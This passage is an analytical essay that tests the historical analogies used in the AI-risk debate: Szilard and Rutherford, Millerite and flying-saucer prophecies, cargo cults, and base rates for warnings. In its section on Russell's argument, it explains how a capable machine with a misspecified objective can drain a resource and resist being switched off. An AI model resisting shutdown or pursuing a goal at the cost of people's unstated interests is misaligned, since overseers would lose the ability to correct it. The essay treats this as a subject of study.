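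Russell counted the hours between Rutherford's speech and Szilard's idea for a chain reaction, whereas Brooks's estimate of centuries was for a working machine. The comparable period in the nuclear case is the twelve years or so from Szilard's idea to the first bomb. That is still far short of centuries, so the example supports Russell's point, but it is less startling than he made it sound.

Myhrvold's miracles are also ideas, and he still thinks AI needs more of them. In a 2025 GeekWire interview, *Former Microsoft CTO Nathan Myhrvold on Bill Gates, AI buzz*, he says that AI can't yet create new abstract concepts and reason about them. He thinks fixing this would take at least one miracle, and at different times has thought that human-level AI needs three to five. He adds that the missing one "could happen tomorrow." Russell's story has much the same moral, that nobody can predict when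 an idea will come, but this also means it could take a century.

In a 2025 interview quoted in *best thing i read this week* (2025), Brooks gave a nuclear example of his own. He said Newton's alchemy was bound to fail because changing one element into another is a matter of nuclear physics, and nobody then knew that atoms had nuclei. Human-level AI, he said, "could be 300 years away because we're dealing in the wrong kind of stuff." This is a good reply to Russell. Newton was about two centuries too early, while Rutherford, who discovered the nucleus, spoke one day before Szilard had his idea. Anyone who uses either man as a precedent needs evidence from outside the story that AI researchers are in his position.

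Russell also offered some evidence about AI itself. He wrote that research was accelerating as parts of the conceptual framework fell into place, that companies were outspending universities, and that senior researchers were noticeably more optimistic than they had been a few years earlier. The last point describes his colleagues' mood, but this evidence still bears on the question more directly than the events of 1933.

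MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) answered Brooks with an analogy to flight rather than nuclear energy. An educated person in 1850 who knew the long history of failed flying machines could reasonably doubt that anyone would fly within 60 years, but had no good grounds for saying that flight was centuries away. MIRI admitted that people in 2015 might instead be like someone in 1750, with much longer to wait.

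MIRI also pointed out an inconsistency in Brooks's argument. He had cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that experts predicted no better than non-experts and that forecasters tended to expect it in 15 to 25 years. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess." In the next paragraph he told everyone to relax, because with spectacular luck the next 30 years might produce an AI with the intentionality of a lizard. Sotala replied in a comment that if nobody knows, Brooks doesn't know either. This is a stronger objection to Brooks than the Rutherford story because it relies only on evidence he had accepted.

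### The variable left out of the objective

Russell argues that a machine can be dangerous because of how it optimises. If it adjusts *n* variables to maximise an objective that depends on only *k* of them, he writes, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible even though the machine did exactly what they asked.

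For example, a river brings a town 100 units of water a day, and a machine decides how many go to the farms (*x*) and how many stay in the river (*y*), so *x* + *y* = 100. The town tells the machine to maximise the harvest, which is 10√*x* tonnes. The objective includes only one of the two variables, so *n* = 2 and *k* = 1. Because every extra unit of water increases the harvest, the machine sets *x* to 100 and *y* to 0, which produces 100 tonnes and leaves the river dry.

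The last few units of water did very little for the farms. If the machine had left 10 units in the river, the harvest would have been about 95 tonnes. But its objective ignores how full the river is, so leaving them there would only have lowered its score. Suppose the townspeople care about the river as much as the harvest, and would score the outcome as 10√*x* + 10√*y*. Their best choice is to split the water evenly, which scores 141.4, compared with 100 for the machine's choice.

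If the town had a worse machine with the same faulty objective, and its pumps could move only 60 units a day, it would pump all 60 and leave 40 in the river. The townspeople would score this at 140.7, almost the best possible. The mistake in the objective does practically no harm until the machine gets better at its job. This is why Russell worried about mainstream AI research and not about "the secret plot of some lone evil genius." AI researchers were trying to make machines better at making decisions, whatever the objective.

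The word "often" is needed because the river might survive by luck. If the crops couldn't use more than 70 units, the machine would gain nothing by taking the other 30. The town could also require the machine to leave 20 units in the river. The machine would then leave exactly 20, but if its pumps also reached the groundwater, it would drain that, because nobody had thought to include groundwater in the rule.

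Russell's second premise, a version of the instrumental convergence thesis, explains why the townspeople might not be able to turn the machine off when they see the dry river. A sufficiently capable machine will prefer to stay on, because it can't water crops while it is off, and it may be able to affect the off switch. The argument depends more on this premise than on the mathematics, because without it people could quickly correct most mistakes.

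A machine's mistakes can do damage before anyone can correct them, even if the machine doesn't resist. Kelly had written on Edge that, as far as he could tell, AIs had not yet made a decision that their creators regretted. MIRI answered with the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose own algorithms nearly bankrupted it faster than anyone could react. Those algorithms were fast but had no goal of staying on, so the case supports Russell's worry about irreversible harm but doesn't test his second premise.

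The argument also assumes that the machine maximises a fixed objective. Russell thought this assumption was standard far beyond AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he points out that control theorists start from a cost function, statisticians from a loss function, and theorists of rational choice from an agent who already has preferences. He says that none of them explains where the objective should come from.

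In his Edge comment, Russell wanted researchers to make alignment with human values part of AI itself, as containment is part of nuclear fusion research. If they did, he concluded, the world need not be headed for grief. He called regulation of basic research infeasible and misdirected.

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed that we stop giving machines fixed objectives. Scott Alexander, the blogger whose essay Cegłowski had recommended, explains the proposal in *Book Review*. The machine treats what people tell it as evidence about what they want, and it never becomes completely sure. It would ask the town before draining the river. If someone tried to switch it off, it would conclude that it had probably misjudged what they wanted and let them.

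The weak point is the list of possibilities the machine starts with. Russell's example is a person who values a paperclip at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A robot that doesn't consider the day of the week can't learn this, however long it watches. If it considers every possible distinction, it will never learn anything general about the person. Russell conceded there was "no working example" of a machine that could handle this kind of problem.

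### What else proponents took from nuclear history

Proponents have used the nuclear case to argue that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, that one person can see a danger coming, and that early action can help. Each claim needs its own evidence, since Rutherford's mistake doesn't show that Szilard's efforts helped.

Russell used the story again in November 2016, again to make a point about experts. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had asked colleagues when superintelligence would arrive. When 67.5% of them answered "more than 25 years," he called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had given that answer himself, and he was worried. Etzioni had not asked about danger. Bostrom had asked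 the 100 most cited AI researchers about it, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

Most of Dafoe and Russell's reply is about these surveys, and only one paragraph covers nuclear history. They use Chernobyl to argue that it is unwise to call a powerful technology free of risk, and Rutherford to argue that it is unwise to say one will never arrive. This time they mention that detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed "a few years later," which is fairer than mentioning only the idea of a chain reaction. But the Rutherford example doesn't answer Etzioni, who argued that superintelligence was far off. By Dafoe and Russell's own reading of his survey, three quarters of his respondents thought it was inevitable. In his published response, Etzioni agreed that claims about AI risk should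 rest on data and didn't mention Rutherford.

Dafoe and Russell also list eminent people who had pointed to the risk, including Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. This appeal to eminence is at odds with the Rutherford story, which shows how wrong an eminent man can be. Alexander's review opens with a rule from Arthur C. Clarke that would reconcile the two. It says that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible, and very probably wrong to call it impossible. Alexander was half joking, but the rule makes some sense. A scientist can show that something is possible by finding one way to do it, but showing that it's impossible means ruling out ways that nobody has thought of. Physicists have occasionally done this, as with perpetual motion machines.

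*Human Compatible* also argues against claims of impossibility. A 2016 report by AI researchers said that superhuman robots were probably not "even possible." Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure, and warned against "betting against human ingenuity," the same lesson he had drawn from Rutherford.

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that important technologies often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists closest to them. Its nuclear example is Enrico Fermi rather than Szilard. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. The other example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and helped achieve it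 in 1903.

Fermi and Wright are stronger examples than Rutherford because they were doing the work themselves. But Fermi was only 90% confident, and a good forecaster who says 90% will be wrong one time in ten. The examples are also one-sided, because both technologies arrived, just as the archive that Andreessen cited contains only false alarms. They leave out cases such as fusion power, which people have said for decades was decades away, and they have been right so far.

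The case for starting early doesn't depend on any of these surprises. MIRI pointed out that it would be little comfort to learn that human-level AI was 200 years away if a safe version was 250 years away. Safety does tend to come after capability, and MIRI quotes Kathleen Fisher's explanation that researchers take no interest in securing a capability until someone has shown that it's possible. Russell makes the same argument for starting early in *Human Compatible*, where he says that if an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. However, astronomers would agree that the asteroid was there and know roughly what a deflection had to do, while people working on AI safety in 2015 had to prepare for a machine that nobody knew how to build.

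### Grace checks the story

MIRI paid for a check of its own precedent, something the critics of AI risk had not done with their cults. People had been citing Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and successfully reduced the risk. The researcher Katja Grace set out to find out whether this was true, and had begun before Bostrom's book came out. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, from April 2014, she asks the historian how Szilard's patent on the chain reaction was supposed to help. She asks whether a patent doesn't usually make something more public, and whether Szilard expected German scientists to leave nuclear weapons alone because he had patented them.

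MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises the results of her 72-page study. Szilard correctly foresaw that a chain reaction would work, that a bomb based on one could be thousands of times as powerful as any before it, and that such bombs could matter in the conflict with Germany.

His actions did much less than the story suggests:

- **The patent.** Szilard took it out secretly in 1934. Grace couldn't establish whether he wanted to keep the technology secret or to bring it to the military's attention, and the patent did neither.
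- **Secrecy among physicists.** He persuaded colleagues to withhold many sensitive results, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Its publication led several powers to start weapons programmes.
- **The German bomb.** Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. This may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind the American one for other reasons.
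- **The warning to Roosevelt.** Szilard and Einstein did alert the president in 1939, and he set up a committee on uranium. The committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

MIRI noted that nobody had separately vetted these conclusions. They are still the most careful work any proponent did on the comparison, and they are awkward for MIRI, which wanted people to start work on AI safety decades ahead. Szilard saw the danger eleven years before the first bomb, but Grace could credit him with only a modest and possibly irrelevant delay to one country's project. A proponent can answer, perhaps rightly, that Szilard was nearly alone and had to improvise, so a larger and earlier effort might do better, but his case can't be the evidence for that.

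A single case wouldn't establish that early action helps, even if it had gone well. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has started a list of early efforts against novel risks, including Szilard's patent. The project aims to assess how well each case fits that description, whether the effort worked and, if it failed, how. The list is the start of a proper reference class for testing the claim, but so far it covers only how well the cases fit.

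Toby Ord (2022), a philosopher at Oxford who thanks Grace for her comments, examined the whole development of the atomic bomb for insights that might apply to AI. He suggests reading this history like another traveller's account of a nearby country, for hints about dangers that might otherwise not come to mind, and warns against treating it as a map. The making of such a technology depends partly on chance, he argues, and might go differently if it could be repeated.

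## How good a precedent apocalyptic movements are

The critics who compared the fear of AI to an apocalyptic cult rarely described a particular cult in detail, though historians and social scientists have studied several closely. Two American groups, the Millerites of the 1840s and a small flying-saucer group in 1954, became the standard examples of what happens when the world doesn't end on the predicted date.

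### The Millerites

William Miller was a prosperous farmer and Baptist lay preacher in New York State. According to a verse in the Book of Daniel, a sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller took the cleansing to mean that fire would destroy the Earth at Christ's return. He read each day as a year and started counting in 457 BC, the year of a Persian decree to rebuild Jerusalem. Subtracting 457 from 2,300 gave him the year 1843.

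Miller began lecturing in 1831, and from 1840 a Boston pastor skilled at publishing turned Miller's message into a national campaign. According to Christianity Today's *William Miller* (2008), Miller once gave more than 300 lectures in six months. Opponents pelted him with eggs and rotten vegetables, but more than 50,000 people believed him.

Miller's followers wanted an exact date for Christ's return. Miller reluctantly named a year, from 21 March 1843 to 21 March 1844, and asked them to keep their faith if his estimate was slightly off. When the year ended without it, many of them reread their Bibles and concluded that Christ would delay for a while to test them. That August a preacher named Samuel Snow announced a new date, 22 October 1844, which Miller accepted only shortly before it came.

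After that day passed too, most of Miller's followers were completely disillusioned, according to the Christian History Institute's *American Adventism*. Hundreds joined the Shakers, who believed that Christ had already returned. Taylor's *The Origins of Millerite Separatism* describes how the rest split. One faction admitted that the date was wrong and went on waiting. Another kept the date but taught that on 22 October Christ had begun a spiritual judgment of mankind and would come to Earth when he finished it. This faction became the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which had nearly twelve million members when Taylor wrote, far more than the original movement.

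### The flying-saucer group

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a Chicago suburb, believed that extraterrestrials were sending her messages by moving her hand as she wrote. They told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would collect her followers beforehand.

Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, saw a chance to test the theory that believers whose prophecy failed would try harder to win converts, because each convert would reassure them. They expected this only if five conditions held: the believers were deeply convinced, they had done things for the belief that were hard to undo, the belief was specific enough for events to refute it, events clearly did refute it, and the believers had one another's support. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, pretending to be believers. According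 to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, they made up a third of its members.

According to their book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), no saucer came, but before dawn on the 21st Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. The members, who had mostly avoided publicity until then, were more convinced than ever and began telephoning newspapers. Festinger made the case a foundation of his theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people who hold conflicting beliefs feel discomfort and change something to reduce it.

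In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly (not Kevin Kelly of *Wired*) used Festinger's recently unsealed papers to argue that every major claim in Festinger's book is false and that the psychologists who wrote it knew this. He found that the group had been recruiting for months. Martin's aliens had told her in the spring to spread the news, and she complained that the police were watching her because of her work with high-school students. In August the group sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers. The psychologists wrote that apparently nobody had printed it, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* had printed it in September.

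*When Prophecy Fails* also interprets similar events differently. In early December, a man came to sell Martin a cemetery plot, and she and a follower lectured him for over an hour. On 18 December, she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. According to Thomas Kelly, the book treats the salesman's visit as part of a period of minimal recruiting and the sergeant's as an example of the group's new zeal.

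Worse, Riecken helped produce the behaviour he was there to observe. The group revered him as "Brother Henry." When Martin first tried to explain away the missing saucers, he called her message "pretty dense" and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her two most important followers, followed him out. Riecken confessed to doubts and begged for help, and Laughead replied with a speech about having given up too much to stop believing. Riecken then went back in and announced ecstatically that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened, started writing, and produced the message that cancelled the flood.

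The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected anyone to pick her up physically. She went on teaching for decades, and the twenty-four volumes of her lessons don't describe or defend the prophecy.

Part of the original account still holds. Members did believe for at least a few days that the flood had been cancelled, and Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in aliens. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure and that Thomas Kelly should have paid more attention to this. Kelly answers that the psychologists had set a stricter standard. They said that events had refuted the Millerites' particular prophecy, not Christianity, so a general belief in saucers shouldn't count either. That seems fair, but his claim that Martin "recanted" is a little strong. Laughead told the same magazine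 that maybe their spirits had been lifted, which sounds more like the Adventists' reinterpretation than an admission of error.

The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on this one case. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* defends the theory by citing many other studies, and notes that Festinger and his colleagues never predicted that belief would always intensify or that the effect would last. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that results from 39 laboratories also cast doubt on one of the theory's main experimental designs, in which people are prompted to act against their beliefs. The laboratories tested nearly 4,900 people.

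Other groups mostly behaved as Martin's really did. Researchers who followed a Baha'i sect after a failed prophecy found that it lost members, conviction and enthusiasm, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions hurt recruitment. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Thomas Kelly argues that groups usually die out after a prophecy fails, and that scholars missed this because surviving groups are easier to find and study. An influential 1985 review listed five groups as survivors, but two had disintegrated at once, a third had lost many members, and nobody can establish what happened to a fourth.

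Most of Miller's and Martin's followers noticed when the predicted day passed, and went home. This weakens a common inference from their stories, that evidence can't change the minds of people who believe in a coming catastrophe, though it doesn't make the prophecies any better.

### Cargo cults

Kevin Kelly traced cargo cults to the Second World War, but they are older. In 1919 people around the Gulf of Papua expected a steamship to bring back their dead ancestors with a cargo of goods, and colonial officials called this the "Vailala Madness." On Tanna, in what is now Vanuatu, followers of a mysterious figure named John Frum were leaving the mission churches and reviving old customs before any American soldier had landed, though their parades with bamboo rifles came later.

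The phrase "cargo cult" first appeared in print in 1945, in a magazine for the Pacific's white settlers, as a warning about what islanders might do if colonial rule loosened. Anthropologists adopted it, and many came to regret this, partly because it put very different movements under one name. They also regretted that it made islanders sound confused about where manufactured goods come from, when the islanders were often reasonably asking why Europeans had so much and shared so little. Some of the movements organised villages, refused to pay taxes or demanded self-government, and it suited colonial officers to treat the leaders as madmen. Nancy McDowell argued in 1988 that cargo cults don't exist as a distinct kind of thing. Lamont Lindstrom, who worked on Tanna, argued in 1993 that Western stories about them reveal more about Western longings than about Melanesia.

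A cargo cult is therefore a poor example of a failed forecast. Nobody can say how many of these movements predicted anything without first separating what the islanders said from what planters and missionaries said about them.

### Whether a base rate exists

Thomas Kelly studied what happens to groups after a prophecy fails. A forecaster would rather know how often such prophecies come true. As evidence on that question, the critics cite lists, such as the one in Just Tech of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world.

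Like the archive of panics that Andreessen cited, those lists collect only failures. They leave out warnings without a date, since these can't expire, and warnings of disasters smaller than the end of the world, many of which came true. They also count one idea several times. Miller's movement, for example, can supply at least two entries, March and October 1844, from a single verse.

Suppose we take the 200 failures at face value anyway. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude old formula, estimates the chance of success on the next try as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes so far and *n* the number of tries. With no successes in 200 tries, this is 1/202, or about 0.5%. If the 200 predictions come from only 20 independent ideas, it is 1/22, or about 4.5%. Few people would ignore a risk of extinction of either size. But no sensible person puts the chance that Miller was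 right as high as 0.5%. We dismiss him because you can't work out when the Earth will burn by counting days in Daniel. That is a judgment about his method, so it comes from the inside view. A critic who wants to dismiss Bostrom as firmly needs an equally good objection to Bostrom's method.

The lists also suffer from a selection effect, a distortion that arises because people can observe only some of the possible cases. If a prophecy of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to add it to the list. Every list of such prophecies that anyone reads will therefore show a success rate of zero, however good the prophets are.

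People dispute how much humanity's survival counts against prophets of extinction. Suppose 200 of them had each had a 10% chance of being right. Humanity's chance of surviving all 200 predictions would have been 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion, so it seems their chances must have been much lower than 10%. One side objects that people can only do this calculation in a world that survived, so survival isn't evidence either way. The other side can answer with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, the prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he couldn't have wondered about it if they had killed him. If the same reasoning applies to extinction, our survival is evidence against the prophets.

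The excuse covers only prophecies that would leave no witnesses. Martin's followers expected to be alive on 22 December, as did everyone outside North America. The excuse doesn't cover near misses either. If AI systems were likely to destroy humanity, they would probably cause some smaller disasters first, which people would survive to record (unless the systems behaved well until it was too late, which Bostrom thought possible). Any prophet of extinction, however foolish, can also use the excuse, so at most it removes a piece of the critics' evidence without giving the proponents any.

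### Warnings from scientists and engineers

Bostrom described a mechanism and invited people to find the fault in it, rather than claiming a revelation. A fairer reference class might therefore be technical warnings of disaster by scientists and engineers, which have a mixed record.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Manufacturers disputed this for years, but the warning was correct. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, soon enough that the layer is now slowly recovering.

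In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines that decade killed far fewer people, and harvests grew faster than the population.

The year 2000 bug is harder to classify. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion on repairs, and very little broke. Either the repairs worked or most of them were unnecessary. Countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests that some of the money was wasted, although those countries benefited from software that others had fixed. Cases like this make false alarms hard to count, because a warning that people heed in time can look exactly like one that was wrong.

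The theory of nuclear winter has never been fully tested. In 1983 five scientists, including Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents in summer. Other modellers soon found a milder "nuclear autumn," but some later studies have again found cooling severe enough to starve billions. The Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 were a smaller, related test. Sagan warned that their smoke could disrupt farming across much of South Asia, but it stayed too low in the atmosphere to do so.

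We can't calculate a rate from four cases that happen to be famous, but they do show that the rate for technical warnings is above zero, unlike taw's figure for beliefs in a coming new world. Bostrom's warning most resembles the one about nuclear winter, since both concern an event that nobody had seen or could safely stage. But his evidence was weaker, because Sagan and his colleagues knew that the bombs existed and understood a good deal about smoke, while in 2014 nobody knew how to build the machine Bostrom described.

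### Comparing the marks

The critics also relied on resemblance, between the AI risk community and apocalyptic movements. Each shared trait can be checked separately. A trait is evidence of a false alarm only if false alarms have it more often than true ones do. Nobody seems to have surveyed the AI risk community of 2014–2017 about these traits, so the evidence is mostly what its members published and did in public.

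The community warning about superintelligence lacks one mark of apocalyptic movements, a set date. Miller named a year and Martin a day, but in 2014 MIRI cited only a survey with a wide spread of dates. The most famous date in the field, 2045, is Kurzweil's, and he was looking forward to it. The lack of a date makes the community less like the Millerites, but it also makes the warning harder to refute.

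Apocalyptic movements promise a rescue, and the worried side of the superintelligence debate fits this pattern in part. Many people on that side did hope for eternal life, as Cegłowski pointed out. Such a promise is also what best separates false alarms from true ones, because Molina and Rowland, whose alarm was true, offered nobody eternal life. But Miller's followers expected Christ to save believers and judge the rest, and Martin's saucers would rescue only a chosen few. Bostrom's catastrophe would spare nobody, and his good outcome would also benefit people who never believed his warning. The exception is the punishing machine that Roko imagined.

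The debate most resembled an apocalyptic movement with a single leader on Less Wrong, where members had learned much of their vocabulary from Yudkowsky's essays. Even there, Robin Hanson disagreed with him at length without any penalty. Outside the forum, nobody had that kind of authority. Bostrom, Russell and Musk had separate careers and reputations, and they disagreed about what to do. In December 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI, which planned to build advanced AI and share it widely. Bostrom argued in a 2017 paper that this sort of openness could make a race between developers more dangerous.

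**Separation from society.** In the summer of 1843 the Millerite preacher Charles Fitch told his listeners to "come out of Babylon," by which he meant every church, Protestant and Catholic, and most Millerites left theirs within months. The AI risk community was instead building ties with mainstream researchers. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought worried outsiders and leading AI researchers together in Puerto Rico, and thousands of people, including the founders of the AI company DeepMind, signed an open letter calling for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial. Musk gave $10 million for such research, and much of the money went to university scientists.

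This evidence may be misleading, though. Taylor argues that historians misjudged the Millerites by relying on their leaders, who needed to preach in the churches and so played down how early ordinary believers had begun to meet separately. The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference likewise needed the goodwill of AI researchers. Around Berkeley, some of the rank and file shared houses, employers and friends, and the open letter doesn't show how closed that life was.

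No event between 2014 and 2017 could have tested how people who warned about superintelligence would respond to being proved wrong. Two of Festinger's five conditions are that events can refute the belief and that they clearly do so. A warning about a machine with no predicted arrival date met neither.

An earlier episode comes closer to the Adventists' case. Around 2001 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was trying to build a superintelligence itself, and its best guess was that it would succeed between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Those years passed without a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky still expected one, much as the Adventists still expected Christ. But well before the dates passed, he had changed his mind about something more important. He had at first wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible, and he came to think that doing so would probably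 kill everyone.

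## How good a precedent Szilard is

Events proved Szilard right, unlike William Miller or Dorothy Martin. Proponents use his story as a lesson about experts who dismiss a danger, so its value as a precedent depends on what he had worked out in 1933, who dismissed it and how good their reasons were.

### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

Physicists in 1933 knew that atoms hold enormous energy, but they could release it from only a few atoms at a time. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that going from one split atom to a useful number means multiplying by more than 10^20. A chain reaction can do this by repeatedly doubling the number of atoms that split.

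Suppose a neutron, an uncharged particle from an atom's nucleus, splits a uranium atom, and this splitting, called fission, releases neutrons that split two more atoms. Those two fissions cause four, the four cause eight, and *n* doublings give 2^*n* fissions. Ten doublings give about a thousand. Eighty give about 1.2 × 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that bombs use. In a bomb, eighty doublings take about a millionth of a second, and splitting half a kilogram releases as much energy as some 10,000 tons of TNT.

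Whether a chain reaction keeps going depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. A uranium fission releases about 2.5 neutrons, but some escape through the surface and impurities absorb others. If each fission causes exactly one more, the reaction runs steadily, as in a power station. If each causes only 0.9, a thousand fissions dwindle to about 350 after ten generations and to none after eighty. In 1933 nobody knew of any reaction in which one neutron released two.

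Rutherford was talking about a different process. In 1932 two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, far more than the proton had carried. But protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so only about one proton in a hundred million split an atom. With protons of a million electron volts, the experimenters would put in about six million times as much energy as they got out. Splitting one lithium atom also didn't cause others to split, so Rutherford was right that this process would never be a source of power.

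### From the idea to the reactor

The main events, in order:

- 11 September 1933: Rutherford dismisses atomic power in a speech to the British Association.
- 12 September 1933: Szilard thinks of a chain reaction carried by neutrons, which nuclei don't repel.
- Spring 1934: Szilard files his first patent application on the idea. He later assigns the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.
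- 1934–1938: Szilard looks for an element that would work. He is wrong about beryllium and then about indium.
- December 1938: Szilard gives up and asks the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. In the same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin find that neutrons have split uranium.
- 3 March 1939: Szilard and Walter Zinn, at Columbia University in New York, detect neutrons coming out of the splitting uranium.
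- 2 August 1939: Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt.
- 2 December 1942: Fermi's team in Chicago starts the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite.

So Szilard had the idea within a day, but the means took more than five years to find and a working reactor took nine. The one-day figure is itself uncertain, because it depends on Szilard's memory. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, give a different order of events. In their account, Szilard first took Rutherford a scheme that used charged particles, and may have turned to neutrons because Rutherford rejected it.

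Szilard didn't discover fission, which was the hard part. Before 1939 hardly anyone besides him had thought of a neutron chain reaction. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau mentioned one in 1934, and John Dunning of Columbia later wrote in his notebook that he had been hoping for one since the early 1930s. But according to Ord, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction independently within about a week of hearing about fission.

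Oppenheimer is a better example than Rutherford of the reversal within "hours" that Russell described. When he heard about fission, he produced a theoretical proof that it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about bombs.

Proponents could also make more use of Fermi's work in Rome. His team split uranium there in 1934 but thought they had made new, heavier elements, and Fermi won a Nobel Prize in 1938 partly for this. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested the same year as the experiments that the nucleus might instead have broken into large pieces, but she offered no proof and almost nobody took it up. For four years, leading physicists produced the key reaction in their laboratories and misread it. Szilard, who was looking for such a reaction, missed it too.

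On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Zinn tested whether fission released neutrons. Russell describes the experiment as a demonstration of fission itself, but Hahn and Strassmann had already shown that. Rays from a gram of rented radium knocked fairly slow neutrons out of a piece of beryllium, and these split some uranium atoms. Szilard and Zinn then looked for neutrons faster than any from the source, which could only have come from the splitting atoms. Herbert Anderson, who was then Fermi's student, writes in his memoir *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* that they saw them on the first try.

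The physicists at Columbia had not shown that a chain reaction would work. They estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made one barely possible, and Anderson thought none of the early experiments on the question was really conclusive. Szilard was right to believe, when he went home that night, that the world was headed for grief, but his belief went well beyond his data.

Fermi had the same data as Szilard but drew a different conclusion. When Szilard first urged him to keep the work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart quotes Szilard's explanation that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Their disagreement is a much closer match for the argument over Bostrom's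 book than Rutherford's speech is, because both men understood the mechanism but disagreed about how to treat an uncertain danger.

### Who ignored Szilard

Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office. Badash and colleagues report that Szilard, who was not yet a nuclear physicist, had proposed a chain reaction using alpha particles (helium nuclei) and protons, not neutrons. The alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford knew from his own laboratory how rarely either step worked, and he complained about the idea to the first person he met in the corridor.

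Other leading British physicists did hear about the neutron version but were cool towards it. They thought, correctly, that Szilard's mechanism was unworkable. They also suspected he was after money because he took out patents, and they found the idea of secret science alien.

The historian Alex Wellerstein, who calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary," told Grace that these physicists weren't fools. Szilard's scheme needed a nuclear process that nobody had observed, and his guesses about it included particles made of two or four neutrons.

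Popular accounts of Szilard tend to leave out his crankish side. *The atomic bomb* (2026), a recent history, describes his 1934 patent as a patent on an "atomic bomb." Szilard did have a bomb in mind, and he warned the British government that someone might be able to build one. He also explained in the patent that a large enough mass of the right substance would explode, as Cartwright (2024) notes in *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split*. But he didn't know what the right substance was, and the Admiralty could hardly build a bomb without it.

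Szilard's fear of atomic weapons came from H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. A fear that starts in science fiction can evidently turn out to be sound.

Not everyone ignored Szilard. The Admiralty kept his idea for a chain reaction secret, and he became known in nuclear physics for a method of concentrating radioactive isotopes. After the discovery of fission, Columbia let him use its laboratories, and within about three months prominent physicists in the United States, Britain and Denmark had agreed at his urging to withhold results. They behaved roughly as scientists should, dismissing his idea while it lacked a mechanism and taking it seriously once it had one.

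Szilard's case is an awkward precedent for its proponents in 2014, who wanted people to act before anyone knew how to build a superintelligent machine. But they can point out how little time the physicists had once fission was discovered. By the end of April 1939, four months after the discovery, the German war office had a secret nuclear project. If people wait until they know how to build the machine, the race to build it may begin at the same time as the precautions.

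Szilard came to think he had been lucky to be ignored. Hargittai writes that he was later glad he hadn't begun his search for a chain reaction in Britain, because the work might have led to a German bomb before a British or American one. The dismissals that proponents treat as a mistake may have made the world safer.

### Whether Rutherford believed it

Russell's quotation, "the merest moonshine," comes from *Nature*'s report of the speech. In *The Times*, Rutherford says that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. But in the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he condemns only the claim that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge," which they could not do then or for years afterward.

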